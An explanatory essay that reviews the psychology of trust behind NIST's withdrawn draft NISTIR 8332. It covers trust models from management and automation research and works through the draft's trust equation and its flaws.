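# The psychology of trust behind NISTIR 8332, Brian Stanton's draft on user trust in AI

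## The NIST draft and the model of trust between people that it starts from

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, by Brian Stanton and Theodore Jensen, is a 29-page draft report on why people do or do not trust AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published it in March 2021 as NISTIR 8332. At the time, many engineers were working out how to measure qualities of AI systems such as accuracy, reliability and explainability. Stanton and Jensen thought this work necessary but incomplete. A system can pass every such test and still go unused, because users decide whether to trust it based on what they perceive.

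Stanton is a psychologist whose earlier work at NIST dealt with passwords, fingerprint readers and other security measures that ordinary people use. Jensen is a computer scientist. For the draft, they reviewed older research on trust and used it to build an equation for a user's trust in an AI system. They ran no experiments. In a NIST news release of 19 May 2021, Stanton described the model as "all based on others' research and the fundamental principles of cognition" and asked other scientists to suggest work that could test it.

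NIST took public comments until 30 July 2021 and planned to publish a final version after that. Instead, it withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. It gave no reason in the withdrawal notice and named no successor. On its *AI User Trust* page, NIST still credits the project with providing the groundwork for newer research on measuring user trust. It describes that research on its *Human-Centered SI* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that replaced "AI" under a September 2026 executive order). Federal employees and members of the public imagined using AI systems in various settings, then filled in questionnaires that earlier researchers had written for trust in automation. Their answers mostly matched the causes and effects that trust theory predicts. This is modest support, because participants only imagined using the systems and didn't have to depend on them. The results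 helped NIST write questions for the field tests in ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.

Jensen continued to work on related topics. NIST lists him as co-author of a taxonomy of the uses of AI (March 2024) and of an interview study on how experts and the public see AI (October 2024), and he later worked on the ARIA reports. As of December 2025, the withdrawn draft was the latest entry in NIST's list of Stanton's publications.

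### Four terms and an evolutionary premise

Suppose a driver leaves her car at a garage she has never used. The mechanic has some degree of skill and honesty, whether or not anyone knows it, and that is his *trustworthiness*. The driver judges him by the state of the workshop and the way he answers her questions, and that judgment is his *perceived trustworthiness*. Her willingness to let him work on the brakes, when she has no means of checking the job, is *trust*. Handing over the keys is *reliance*. These often don't go together. A superb mechanic may get no customers because his workshop is filthy, and a driver who breaks down fifty miles from the next garage may hand her keys to a man she does not trust at all.

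In Stanton and Jensen's account, trust and distrust evolved in prehistory because depending on other people brought the benefits of cooperation but also exposed everyone to cheats. Both simplify an uncertain future by ruling out some outcomes, an idea they take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They also cite game theory, where players do well if they trust conditionally and distinguish reliable partners from unreliable ones. This shows that the strategy works, but not that people inherited a mental mechanism for it. The draft supports that further claim with citations but little argument.

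Stanton and Jensen treat distrust as something other than a shortage of trust. They describe a puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Most guess "add two" and then test only sequences that fit that guess, so they never discover that the rule allows any rising series. People whom experimenters had first put in a distrustful frame of mind were more likely to try sequences that broke their own rule, and they did better. Later evidence on AI also suggests that trust and distrust are separate. Scharowski and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on the field's most common trust questionnaire. Its designers had meant it to measure one thing, but the ratings fell into two factors, one for trust and one for distrust. That result is hard to reconcile with the draft's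 own equation, which puts everything on a single scale with indiscriminate distrust at zero.

### Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model

Stanton and Jensen draw on management research for the causes of trust. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wanted to explain why one particular person (the trustor) trusts another particular person (the trustee). Earlier writers had tended to confuse trust with its causes and effects, and much of the paper is spent distinguishing them.

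They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not she can monitor or control what happens. Cooperation without vulnerability is not evidence of trust. For example, an employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, which leaves the employee with little to lose. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, and they avoid bringing him bad news for that reason.

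What makes a trustee seem worth the exposure? Mayer and colleagues name three perceived qualities:

- Ability is skill in some specific domain. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to this trustor in particular, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Somebody devoted to profit at all costs does have a principle, but has integrity only in the eyes of people who share it.

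Their example is an employee sizing up a possible mentor. The mentor knows the profession and the company and is politically astute, so she is able to help, but that doesn't mean she will. She has also dealt honourably with others and her actions match her words, which suggests integrity. It may still be unwise for the employee to tell her about a mistake he has made, because if she has no particular attachment to him, she may use the information for the company's good and at his expense. Benevolence would reduce that risk, but a benevolent mentor without ability may tell the wrong people and hurt the career she meant to help.

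A perceived lack of any one quality can undermine trust, but Mayer and colleagues don't require all three. They imagine a capable manager who treats other people badly but has repeatedly looked after one employee. That employee might trust the manager, or might expect to be treated badly too. They think this depends partly on the employee's *propensity to trust*, a stable readiness to trust people in general that varies with personality, upbringing and culture. Propensity matters most before the trustor knows anything about the trustee, but it still affects how the trustor interprets the evidence afterwards.

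Trust is still only a willingness. Whether the trustor acts on it depends on a second quantity, *perceived risk*, which covers the gains and losses she sees in the situation apart from her relationship with the trustee. Mayer and colleagues propose a threshold:

trust > perceived risk → the trustor takes the risk

trust < perceived risk → she does not

A supervisor might therefore give an employee a minor account but keep a major one, while trusting him equally in both cases. The paper offers no common unit for the two quantities, so the rule helps organize the ideas, but nobody can calculate with it as it stands.

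Finally, the outcome changes the supervisor's view of the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity. Handling the account well raises it, failure lowers it, and the supervisor's next decision starts from the revised view. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, when a newcomer can ask others about someone's record, and benevolence to matter more as the two people get to know each other. Heavy supervision can keep trust from growing, because good behaviour under tight control looks like obedience.

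Stanton and Jensen adopt most of this model. Propensity becomes their "User Trust Potential", and the perceived qualities of the trustee become "Perceived System Trustworthiness". Their one substantive change is to treat the riskiness of the task as part of how trustworthy the system seems, whereas Mayer and colleagues keep risk separate from trust and compare the two.

### How well the model has held up

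The draft calls this the most widely cited work on trust, but that is not evidence that it is right. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) is the best test of it among people at work. The paper is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, and combines 132 independent samples. The middle column below gives each factor's correlation with trust, corrected for imprecise measurement, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column gives the factor's weight when the other three are held constant.

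| Factor | Correlation with trust | Weight with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | .67 | .39 |
| Perceived benevolence | .63 | .26 |
| Perceived integrity | .62 | .15 |
| Propensity to trust | .27 | .12 |

All four factors are worth including. The values in the last column drop sharply because the three perceived qualities overlap considerably, and I would not rely heavily on the exact ranking.

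The link from trust to action is weaker. Across 13 samples and 1,384 people, trust correlated at .42 with risk taking, such as delegating an important task or going without monitoring. That leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Colquitt and colleagues also found that the data fit better when perceptions of the trustee could affect risk taking directly, and not only through trust, as Mayer and colleagues had proposed. Among people with equal trust, those who saw more ability or integrity in the trustee took more risks.

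These are correlations, so they cannot show that causation runs in the direction Mayer and colleagues proposed. Results also varied between studies by much more than chance would produce. The studies measured trust in leaders and coworkers, not in machines.

### Whether the model fits machines

Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to a trustee "who is perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". They illustrate the limit with a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain. He takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party. Weather forecasters supply information but do not control the rain, so the farmer's opinion of their accuracy only affects how much risk he perceives.

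The 1995 model's volition condition is awkward for the draft if it is applied strictly to AI. A doctor's opinion of a diagnostic program's accuracy would then be much like the farmer's opinion of the forecast, and would belong under risk. Benevolence is even harder to apply to AI, because it means a personal attachment to the trustor. Stanton and Jensen leave the volition condition out of their summary of the model.

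Stanton and Jensen argue that people treat computers socially whether or not it makes sense to. Their evidence is a 1990s research programme called "computers as social actors". Researchers took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the finding still held. It often did. People were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them, and confided in computers that had first "confided" in them. The participants were experienced users, and the machines had plain text interfaces. Stanton and Jensen reason that if our habits of trust evolved for dealing with people, it is natural that they extend to automation.

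Politeness differs from trust, though, and the participants did not necessarily believe that anyone was there. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that the effects appeared even in users who explicitly denied that computers warranted social treatment. These users behaved socially toward computers without perceiving volition in them, and the 1995 definition of trust requires that perception.

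Stanton and Jensen also cite a review by Madhavan and Wiegmann of studies that compared trust in automated and human aids. People tend to see machines as invariant and humans as flexible, and they expect automation to perform flawlessly. They therefore lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error. (The draft compares errors by automation with errors by "automated aids", evidently a slip for human aids.) More humanlike automation seems to recover trust more easily. Stanton and Jensen wonder whether people will still expect machines to be invariant as AI arrives, since AI can give different answers to the same request. The finding about errors is in tension with the social-actors research, because people who treated machines just like people would forgive them just as readily.

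Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 politeness experiment from the social-actors research as closely as she could and did not find the original effect. The experiment tested whether people are polite to computers as they are to each other, giving kinder answers when the one they are judging asks the questions. Participants learned 20 facts about American culture from a computer, took a test, and then read the computer's praise of its own teaching. Some rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. In 1994, with ten people in each group, the average ratings were 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar had 132 participants, and both groups averaged 5.7.

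Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer giving any sort of social response was novel in the early 1990s but is ordinary now, so the effect may hold only for emerging technology. Her experiment included no novel machine, so it could not test this, and a sceptic might equally suspect that the original result, from twenty students, was a fluke. She also suggests that participants used to cloud computing may have assumed that the first computer could see what they typed into the second, and so been polite to both.

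Results from work with robots have also mostly gone against the theory. When Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) adapted the experiment in Nass, Moon and Carney's *Are People Polite to Computers* (1999) to robots, the data did not support their hypotheses. In *One size fits all*, a 2026 study of a task that measures small acts of consideration, participants were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

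Chatbots are a harder case because they talk. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the effect should still hold for them, since they are still emerging and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. This has yet to be established, and the existing evidence looks mixed. According to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), users judge polite systems more trustworthy, even though there is no sincere intent behind the politeness. Yet in *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, a study of feedback in education, participants rated a chatbot lower than a human on benevolence, the quality one would expect to transfer poorly from people to machines. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI beat humans at creating a feeling of closeness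 only when it was labelled as human. If people applied social rules automatically to anything that talks, the label should have mattered much less.

Some philosophers would reject extending this model to machines whatever the experiments showed. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", Annette Baier argued that people feel betrayed when trust fails but only disappointed when reliance does. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, and if he had slept in one day they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. In 2020, Mark Ryan argued that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no feelings towards its users and cannot answer for what it does. He also argued that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people who are responsible.

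The 1995 condition is weaker because it concerns only what the trustor perceives. Someone who believes that a chatbot wishes her well trusts it in Mayer and colleagues' sense, even if she is wrong about the chatbot. Ryan could therefore be right about what AI is, and psychologists would still have something real to measure. The model is much less useful for a user who sees only a tool, and her position is closer to the farmer's. Both kinds of user are probably common. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that "trust in AI" is not one thing and varies with the system, the person and the context. People probably trust a music recommender differently from a chatbot companion, for example.

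## Trust in automation according to Lee and See and to Hoff and Bashir

Bonnie Muir, an early researcher on how people work with automation, observed that some customers use bank machines and others avoid them, although the machines are the same. She concluded, in a passage that Stanton and Jensen quote, that the customers must differ in "something they bring to the situation". At the time, people commonly assumed that a machine's technical properties alone determine how people behave towards it. Muir's inference is a little hasty, since a customer who lives next door to her branch may not need the machine. But trust could plausibly explain the difference, and experimenters could measure it.

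Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), had people run a simulated milk pasteurization plant. The operators had to heat the milk enough without burning it. They adjusted the heating by hand, but could either set the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Muir and Moray made the pump respond exactly as requested, with a constant error, or with a random error. They varied the accuracy of the pump's display in the same three ways, making nine versions of the plant, and asked the operators to rate their trust.

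Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they didn't. They also checked trusted automation less often. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Because Muir and Moray controlled the errors, the experiment is good evidence that errors reduce trust. But the link between trust and use is only a correlation, and it could partly be explained by operators coming to trust whatever they had got used to.

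### Trust as an attitude

Many more studies followed, and their results often seemed to conflict. Lee and See tried to reconcile them in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), nearly all later studies of trust in automation have adopted this definition.

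Earlier writers had called trust a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See put these four in order, using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. For example, a pilot who has seen her autopilot hold its altitude on every flight believes it is reliable. She therefore feels she can count on it, which is the attitude, and so she intends to use it on the next flight. She then switches it on, and this behaviour is called reliance.

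The order matters because factors other than trust can affect each step. The pilot may trust the autopilot but fly by hand because setting it up takes too much effort, or because she is more confident in her own flying. She may also intend to use it but run out of time. A researcher who recorded only whether she switched it on would mistake all of these for a lack of trust. Mayer and colleagues' "willingness to be vulnerable" is already an intention, so trust in Lee and See's sense comes one step earlier.

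Self-confidence is the best-documented of these other influences. In one study that Lee and See review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. In another, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed equally well.

### Performance, process and purpose

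Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds and match each with a quality from the 1995 model of trust between people.

| Basis of trust | What the user knows about the automation | Counterpart between people |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What it does, and how reliably | Ability |
| Process | How it works, and whether its method suits the situation | Integrity |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it | Benevolence |

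The first row is a straightforward match, and the second is a looser one. A person of integrity keeps to acceptable principles, and the nearest equivalent in a machine is an algorithm that the user can understand and that suits the job. In the third row, Lee and See address the problem that machines have no goodwill by arguing that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers.

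That answer only partly works. Lee and See describe purpose both as whether people are using the automation as its designers intended and as whether it seems well disposed towards the user. The first can be true without the second. For example, a gambler uses a slot machine as its designers intended, but the machine doesn't seem well disposed towards the gambler.

Users also infer one basis of trust from another. An operator who has watched a pump for a week may infer how its controller works, and one who has read what the controller is for may expect it to perform well. If what users infer conflicts with what they observe, they trust the automation less. Trust that rests on several bases tends to be sturdier than trust based only on a good track record, which may be why researchers have found trust in automation robust in some studies and fragile in others.

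Based on research on romantic couples, Muir expected trust in machines to move through the three bases in a fixed order. Partners first find each other predictable, then dependable, and eventually have faith in each other. In the milk plant, she and Moray found the reverse. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that a new operator has read a description of what the automation is for but has not yet seen it perform, so purpose has to come first.

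The reversed sequence has not held up well. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and recruited twelve male students in Japan, three of whom she excluded because they let the plant crash. Among the other nine, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. FORRT's atlas entry on *Trust in automation. Part II* lists the published version of this work as a failed replication. But nine people is a very small sample, and the ratings of predictability and dependability overlapped so much that a statistical procedure could easily favour one over the other by chance. Lee and See's explanation is consistent with either result because it allows any order that fits the information available, which also makes it hard to test.

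The replication gives some support to the more important finding, that trust and use of automation rise together. The correlation between trust and time in automatic mode was a modest .31. Because the 324 ratings came from only nine people, this result is less certain than it would be with 324 independent ratings. These students also left the pump on automatic much more often, about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original experiment.

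### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See judge trust by its *calibration*, or how well it matches what the automation can do, so more trust is not always better. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and can lead to *misuse*, where people rely on automation that is failing or unsuited to the task. Undertrust falls short of that capability and can lead to *disuse*, where people reject automation that would have helped.

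Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. For disuse, they cite the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, who found that some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Zuboff also quotes an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and said of the computerized version, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". Lee and See think that trust is partly a calculation and partly a judgment about what category a thing belongs to, but that emotion has the strongest influence.

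Neither kind of behaviour proves that trust was wrong, though. Watching a reliable system takes time from other work, and Moray later argued that an operator who checks it only occasionally may be dividing their attention sensibly. Such an operator will sometimes miss a failure without having trusted the system too much.

Calibration alone is too crude a standard, so Lee and See add *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. When functional specificity is high, a person trusts each part or mode of a system according to what that part or mode can do. When temporal specificity is high, her trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

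A hypothetical system reads medical scans, half of them routine and half of rare types. It is right on 90% of the routine scans and 60% of the rare ones. A radiologist trusts it as if it were right on 75% of each kind.

| Type of scan | System is right | Radiologist's trust | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 75% | Undertrust by 15 points |
| Rare | 60% | 75% | Overtrust by 15 points |
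| All scans | 75% | 75% | None |

On average she is perfectly calibrated, but her trust is wrong on every scan. It has no resolution, because it stays the same despite a 30-point difference in accuracy between the two types. Suppose she has 100 scans of each type, has time to recheck 50 of them, and catches every error she rechecks. If she divides her checks evenly between the types, she can expect to catch 12.5 of the system's 50 errors. If she rechecks only rare scans, she can expect to catch 20. A colleague who trusts the system at 80% on routine scans and 50% on rare ones is worse calibrated on average, since she undertrusts it by 10 points on both, but she knows that the rare scans need more checking.

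The example simplifies by measuring trust and accuracy in the same unit. Researchers usually ask people to mark their trust on a scale from something like "not at all" to "extremely high". A mark three quarters of the way along doesn't mean the person expects the system to be right 75% of the time. Lee and See draw trust and capability as the two axes of a diagram, but don't say how to convert one into the other.

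In Muir and Moray's plant, operators' distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of that component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. So people do distinguish between parts of a system, though not always correctly. The radiologist's problem is harder than the operators' because nothing on the screen shows her that the same program has become less reliable.

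Lee and See use "distrust" to mean undertrust, or trust that falls short of what a system can do. A person who refuses to use a hopeless system therefore has calibrated trust, even if she feels hostile towards it. In the NIST draft, Stanton and Jensen follow Luhmann, for whom distrust means looking for reasons why someone might let you down, so a person can trust and distrust the same party at once, as in "trust but verify". A radiologist who accepts a system's routine readings and rechecks all the rare ones is acting on distrust in the draft's sense, but she may show none in Lee and See's sense if her trust matches the system's abilities.

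### How use changes trust

Trust and use affect each other. People mostly learn what automation can do by relying on it, so an operator who starts with slightly too little trust may never see the evidence that would change her mind. An operator who starts with slightly more trust turns the automation on, watches it work, and trusts it more the next day. Lee and See think this loop may explain why people differ so much in their trust. It would also explain the differences in trust among Muir's bank customers, which might have been small at the start.

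The loop is stronger for some kinds of automation than for others. A system that highlights possible targets on a screen shows its suggestions even to people who ignore them, but operators can't see how an automatic pump controller performs while they run the pump by hand. This may be one reason trust in such controllers does not fully recover after their reliability improves.

Trust also lags behind events. In experiments by John Lee and Moray, a first-order differential equation could describe how trust changed after a fault. In its simplest form, such an equation is:

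rate of change of trust = (the level that current performance supports − present trust) ÷ time constant

In an invented example, an operator's trust stands at 80, a lasting fault reduces the level the system deserves to 50, and the time constant is ten minutes. Her trust falls fastest at first, reaching about 61 after ten minutes and 54 after twenty. During that time she overtrusts the system, even though she is learning from what she sees. A shorter time constant means higher temporal specificity. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in the overall pattern of operators' reliance.

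The size of a fault is a poor predictor of how much it reduces trust. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, presumably because operators can learn to correct for a constant one. Some studies suggest that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below a certain point, but their estimates of that point range from 60% to 90%. Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust.

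### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

Lee and See acknowledged that personality, organizations and culture affect trust, but they found very little research on their role in trust in automation. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir had more research to draw on, and their 2015 review covers 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. Each paper had to report an experiment in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal and researchers measured how trust or related behaviour varied with another factor. Hoff and Bashir sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers.

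*Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. One of Muir's bank customers may be warier of machines than another. *Situational trust* changes from one occasion to another, depending on outside circumstances such as workload and risk, and on the person's own state, such as mood and self-confidence. The same customer may withdraw a small sum from the machine but take his shop's weekly earnings to the counter.

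*Learned trust* comes from experience, and Hoff and Bashir divide it in two. Initial learned trust is the trust the customer has before his first withdrawal, based on the bank's reputation, his experience with ticket machines, and a friend's story about a swallowed card. Dynamic learned trust develops as he uses the machine and sees how well it works. Design features such as the machine's appearance also affect this trust, because they change how he interprets its performance.

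Disposition, like propensity in Mayer and colleagues' model, should matter most at the start. *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier research which found that disposition affected how trustworthy automation seemed before people used it, but not after long exposure. A trusting disposition also differs from gullibility. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but they call for more research.

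The situation can greatly affect how well people monitor automation. Operators whose only job was to monitor it caught almost all of its failures, but those with other tasks as well missed many more, and experienced pilots did no better. In one flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control improved people's detection of later failures.

Gibson and colleagues' experiment followed trust over repeated use. They gave 49 students the role of a banker who lent money to a "runner", either a person or a small humanoid robot. The runner collected boxes in a virtual maze and promised to return the loan with half the earnings. It kept this promise for three rounds, broke it for two, and kept it again in the last. The researchers had recorded all of the runner's behaviour in advance. Ratings on the trust questionnaire rose by 0.27 points a round at first. They then dropped by 1.06 after the first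 broken promise, which undid about four rounds of growth, and by another 0.40 after the second. Disposition also predicted how participants' trust changed, so it still had an influence after they had some experience of their partner.

A robot that keeps the money differs from a faulty pump, however, because the researchers had told participants that the robot was self-preserving, which made its broken promises look deliberate. People may more easily forgive machines that merely fail. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, studied drivers of a highly automated car that occasionally asked them to take over because of a fault. Trust fell right after the request, then resumed rising as the car drove without errors.

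Hoff and Bashir explain better than Lee and See why two people trust the same machine differently, and why one person's trust changes from day to day. But their layers describe where trust comes from, not whether it is justified. A customer may trust a bank machine because of his personality, a good mood or a hundred successful withdrawals, and he may be right or wrong in each case. To judge whether he is right, one needs to compare his trust with the machine's capability, as Lee and See do.

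Both reviews treat trust as an influence on reliance that other factors can outweigh. Trust guides people most when automation is too complex for them to understand fully and when no procedure covers the situation. Gibson and colleagues cite Hoff and Bashir among the evidence that people use trusted automation more and monitor it less, especially under uncertainty. Trust predicts reliance much less well when people have no time to switch the automation on, or when setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

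The two accounts differ on where some of these influences belong. Lee and See keep perceived risk separate from trust, as one of several things that combine with trust to form an intention. Hoff and Bashir count perceived risk and self-confidence among the causes of situational trust. Stanton and Jensen consider Hoff and Bashir's three layers compatible with Mayer and colleagues' model, and pair situational trust with perceived risk, but in that model risk is separate from trust and weighed against it.

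This affects what a researcher should conclude when, for example, a confident surgeon ignores a planning tool. In Lee and See's account, she may trust the tool as much as her colleagues do but trust herself more, whereas in Hoff and Bashir's, her confidence may have lowered her trust in the tool. John Lee and Moray's experiments support the first explanation, at least for self-confidence, because operators' trust in a controller was independent of how confident they were in themselves.

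## How the draft separates user trust from system trustworthiness

Stanton and Jensen's main lesson from this research is that a system's trustworthiness affects trust only as far as the user perceives it. Suppose the maker of a diagnostic program raises its accuracy from 85% to 95% without changing anything on the screen. The program now deserves more trust, but a doctor who hasn't heard about the improvement has no reason to give it more. She may notice fewer mistakes over the next few months, and then her trust will probably grow. But if she hears a false rumour that the new version is worse, her trust may fall.

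NISTIR 8332 challenges the engineering habit of defining trustworthiness by how a system performs, which it traces to an email that Bill Gates sent to all Microsoft employees in 2002. Gates promised "Trustworthy Computing", meaning systems that customers could always rely on to be available and to secure their information. A 2019 engineering standard defines trustworthiness as an item's "ability to perform as and when required". With such a definition, engineers can list the characteristics a system needs, decide how to measure each one, and set a pass mark. But a pass mark describes the system, and people with different personalities and experience will respond to the same system differently.

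NISTIR 8332 argues that AI makes the problem worse because users have less evidence for judging a system. AI can find patterns in more data than a person can take in, so a user often can't check an answer by doing the task herself. The system may also change as it learns.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that passing tests doesn't guarantee trust. It leaves open how much passing them usually helps. In Muir and Moray's milk plant study, trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and people who use a system every day have many chances to notice whether it is competent.

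### Building the equation

Stanton and Jensen consider one user, one system and one context, such as a doctor using a diagnostic program in a critical care unit. They split her trust, T, into two parts:

T = UTP × PST

User Trust Potential (UTP) covers the user's personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience with other AI systems. Perceived System Trustworthiness (PST) is how trustworthy the user finds a particular system for a particular task. Both run from 0 to 1, so the user's trust in the system, T, does too. A user with a UTP of 0 distrusts every AI system, while one with a UTP of 1 trusts each system as much as it seems to deserve.

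PST also has two parts:

PST = UX × PTT

UX stands for user experience. It is a single usability score that combines such things as the time a task takes, the number of errors and the user's satisfaction. Perceived Technical Trustworthiness (PTT) comes from nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each contributes its *pertinence* multiplied by its *sufficiency*, and PTT is the sum of the nine products:

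PTT = sum of (pertinence × sufficiency)

Pertinence is how much a characteristic matters for the task. The doctor rates each one from 1 to 10, and dividing each rating by the total turns the ratings into shares that add up to 1:

pertinence = rating ÷ sum of all nine ratings

Sufficiency is how good the system's score on that characteristic is, given what is at stake. The score is a percentage, and risk runs from 1 (low) to 10 (high):

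sufficiency = measured value ÷ risk

Because the same risk figure divides all nine values, the whole equation reduces to a single line, which the draft doesn't print but which makes its behaviour easier to see:

T = UTP × UX × (weighted average of the measured values) ÷ risk

Stanton and Jensen call the equation illustrative. They multiply user trust potential (UTP) by perceived system trustworthiness (PST), and user experience (UX) by perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT), only as a starting point, and say that research must find the real relationships. They also admit that people with a high UTP may see systems as more trustworthy, in which case UTP and PST aren't independent. NIST likewise says on its project page that the equation illustrates how various factors contribute to trust, and leaves precise measurement to later research.

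The draft poses seven research questions:

1. Which attributes make up User Trust Potential?
2. Which user experience measures influence trust?
3. How do they influence it?
4. How should researchers measure pertinence?
5. What is the criterion for sufficiency?
6. What scale does sufficiency use?
7. How do you rate risk?

Between them, these questions cover every input except the measured values, which the authors expected other groups at NIST to supply.

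The draft doesn't define the nine characteristics either. Its table of contents lists a table of definitions that is missing from the document, and the Future of Life Institute (2021), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, asked NIST to provide one. *Understanding "Trustworthy" AI*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, takes definitions from earlier NIST publications. According to the summary, accountability involves traceability, or keeping a record of events. But the doctor in the draft rates accountability highly because she must take full responsibility for the diagnosis. If engineers scored the system's record-keeping and the doctor rated her own exposure to blame, the equation would multiply two different things.

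### The doctor and the student

The draft has two examples. The doctor is 56 and cautious, with low technical competence but a lot of experience with AI. She uses the diagnostic program in critical care, where the risk is 10. The other user is an adventurous student of 26, technically competent but new to AI, who gets music suggestions on a college campus at a risk of 2. Stanton and Jensen supply these ratings and measured values:

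| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Diagnostic program's value | Student's rating | Music system's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
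| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |
| Sum of ratings | 65 | | 44 | |

NISTIR 8332 completes the calculation only for accuracy, which contributes 0.011 to the doctor's PTT and 0.092 to the student's. The totals that follow do not appear in the draft, but readers can calculate them from its figures.

The diagnostic program's values average 73.6% when weighted by the doctor's ratings. Dividing by a risk of 10 gives a PTT of about 0.074. The music system's values average only 57.6%, but dividing by a risk of 2 gives a PTT of about 0.288, almost four times as high as the diagnostic program's.

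These totals are also the highest T could be, since the draft gives neither person a UTP or UX score. If both had a UTP of 0.8 and a UX of 0.9, T would be 0.053 for the doctor and 0.207 for the student.

Three of the doctor's weights in the draft are wrong. The draft gives her weight for accuracy as 9/65 = 0.1238, but 9/65 is 0.138. It lists objectivity and security at 0.07 each, but both should be 0.046. The errors offset each other, so the printed weights would give almost the same total, 0.073.

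The direction of the result is reasonable. In its news release, NIST imagined a music program and a cancer program with identical scores on all nine factors, and suggested that users might trust only the music program. A wrong diagnosis is much harder to undo than a bad song choice, which a listener can skip.

### Testing the equation

The size of the result is harder to defend. At a risk of 10, a diagnostic program that scores 100% on everything, used by a perfectly trusting doctor through a perfect interface, gets a T of 0.1. Stanton and Jensen describe T as the likelihood that the user will trust the system, so taken literally, this means there is a one-in-ten chance that the doctor will trust the best possible program.

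NISTIR 8332 warns against reading its trust scores as literal probabilities and presents them as a way to express differences in trust. That is a fair answer to anyone who takes 0.1 as a forecast, but the differences are odd too. The flawless diagnostic program gets the same score as a music system with a weighted average of 20% and a risk of 2. The scores also depend on the choice of scale. If the doctor rated risk from 1 to 5 and chose 5, her program's score would double, although neither her opinion nor the danger had changed.

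Much of the trouble comes from how the draft treats risk. Stanton and Jensen count it as part of perceived trustworthiness, because people judge a system for a particular task, while the 1995 model weighs it against trust. Context surely affects such judgments. A doctor may reasonably doubt that a program tested on healthy adults will work for critical care patients. But suppose she thinks the program is equally accurate in both settings and only the stakes differ. Under the draft's equation, she must find it less trustworthy in critical care. Under the 1995 model, she can find it equally trustworthy and still decline to rely on it there, because errors could do more harm. The 1995 model seems to describe a careful doctor better, and it explains the contrast between medicine and music equally well.

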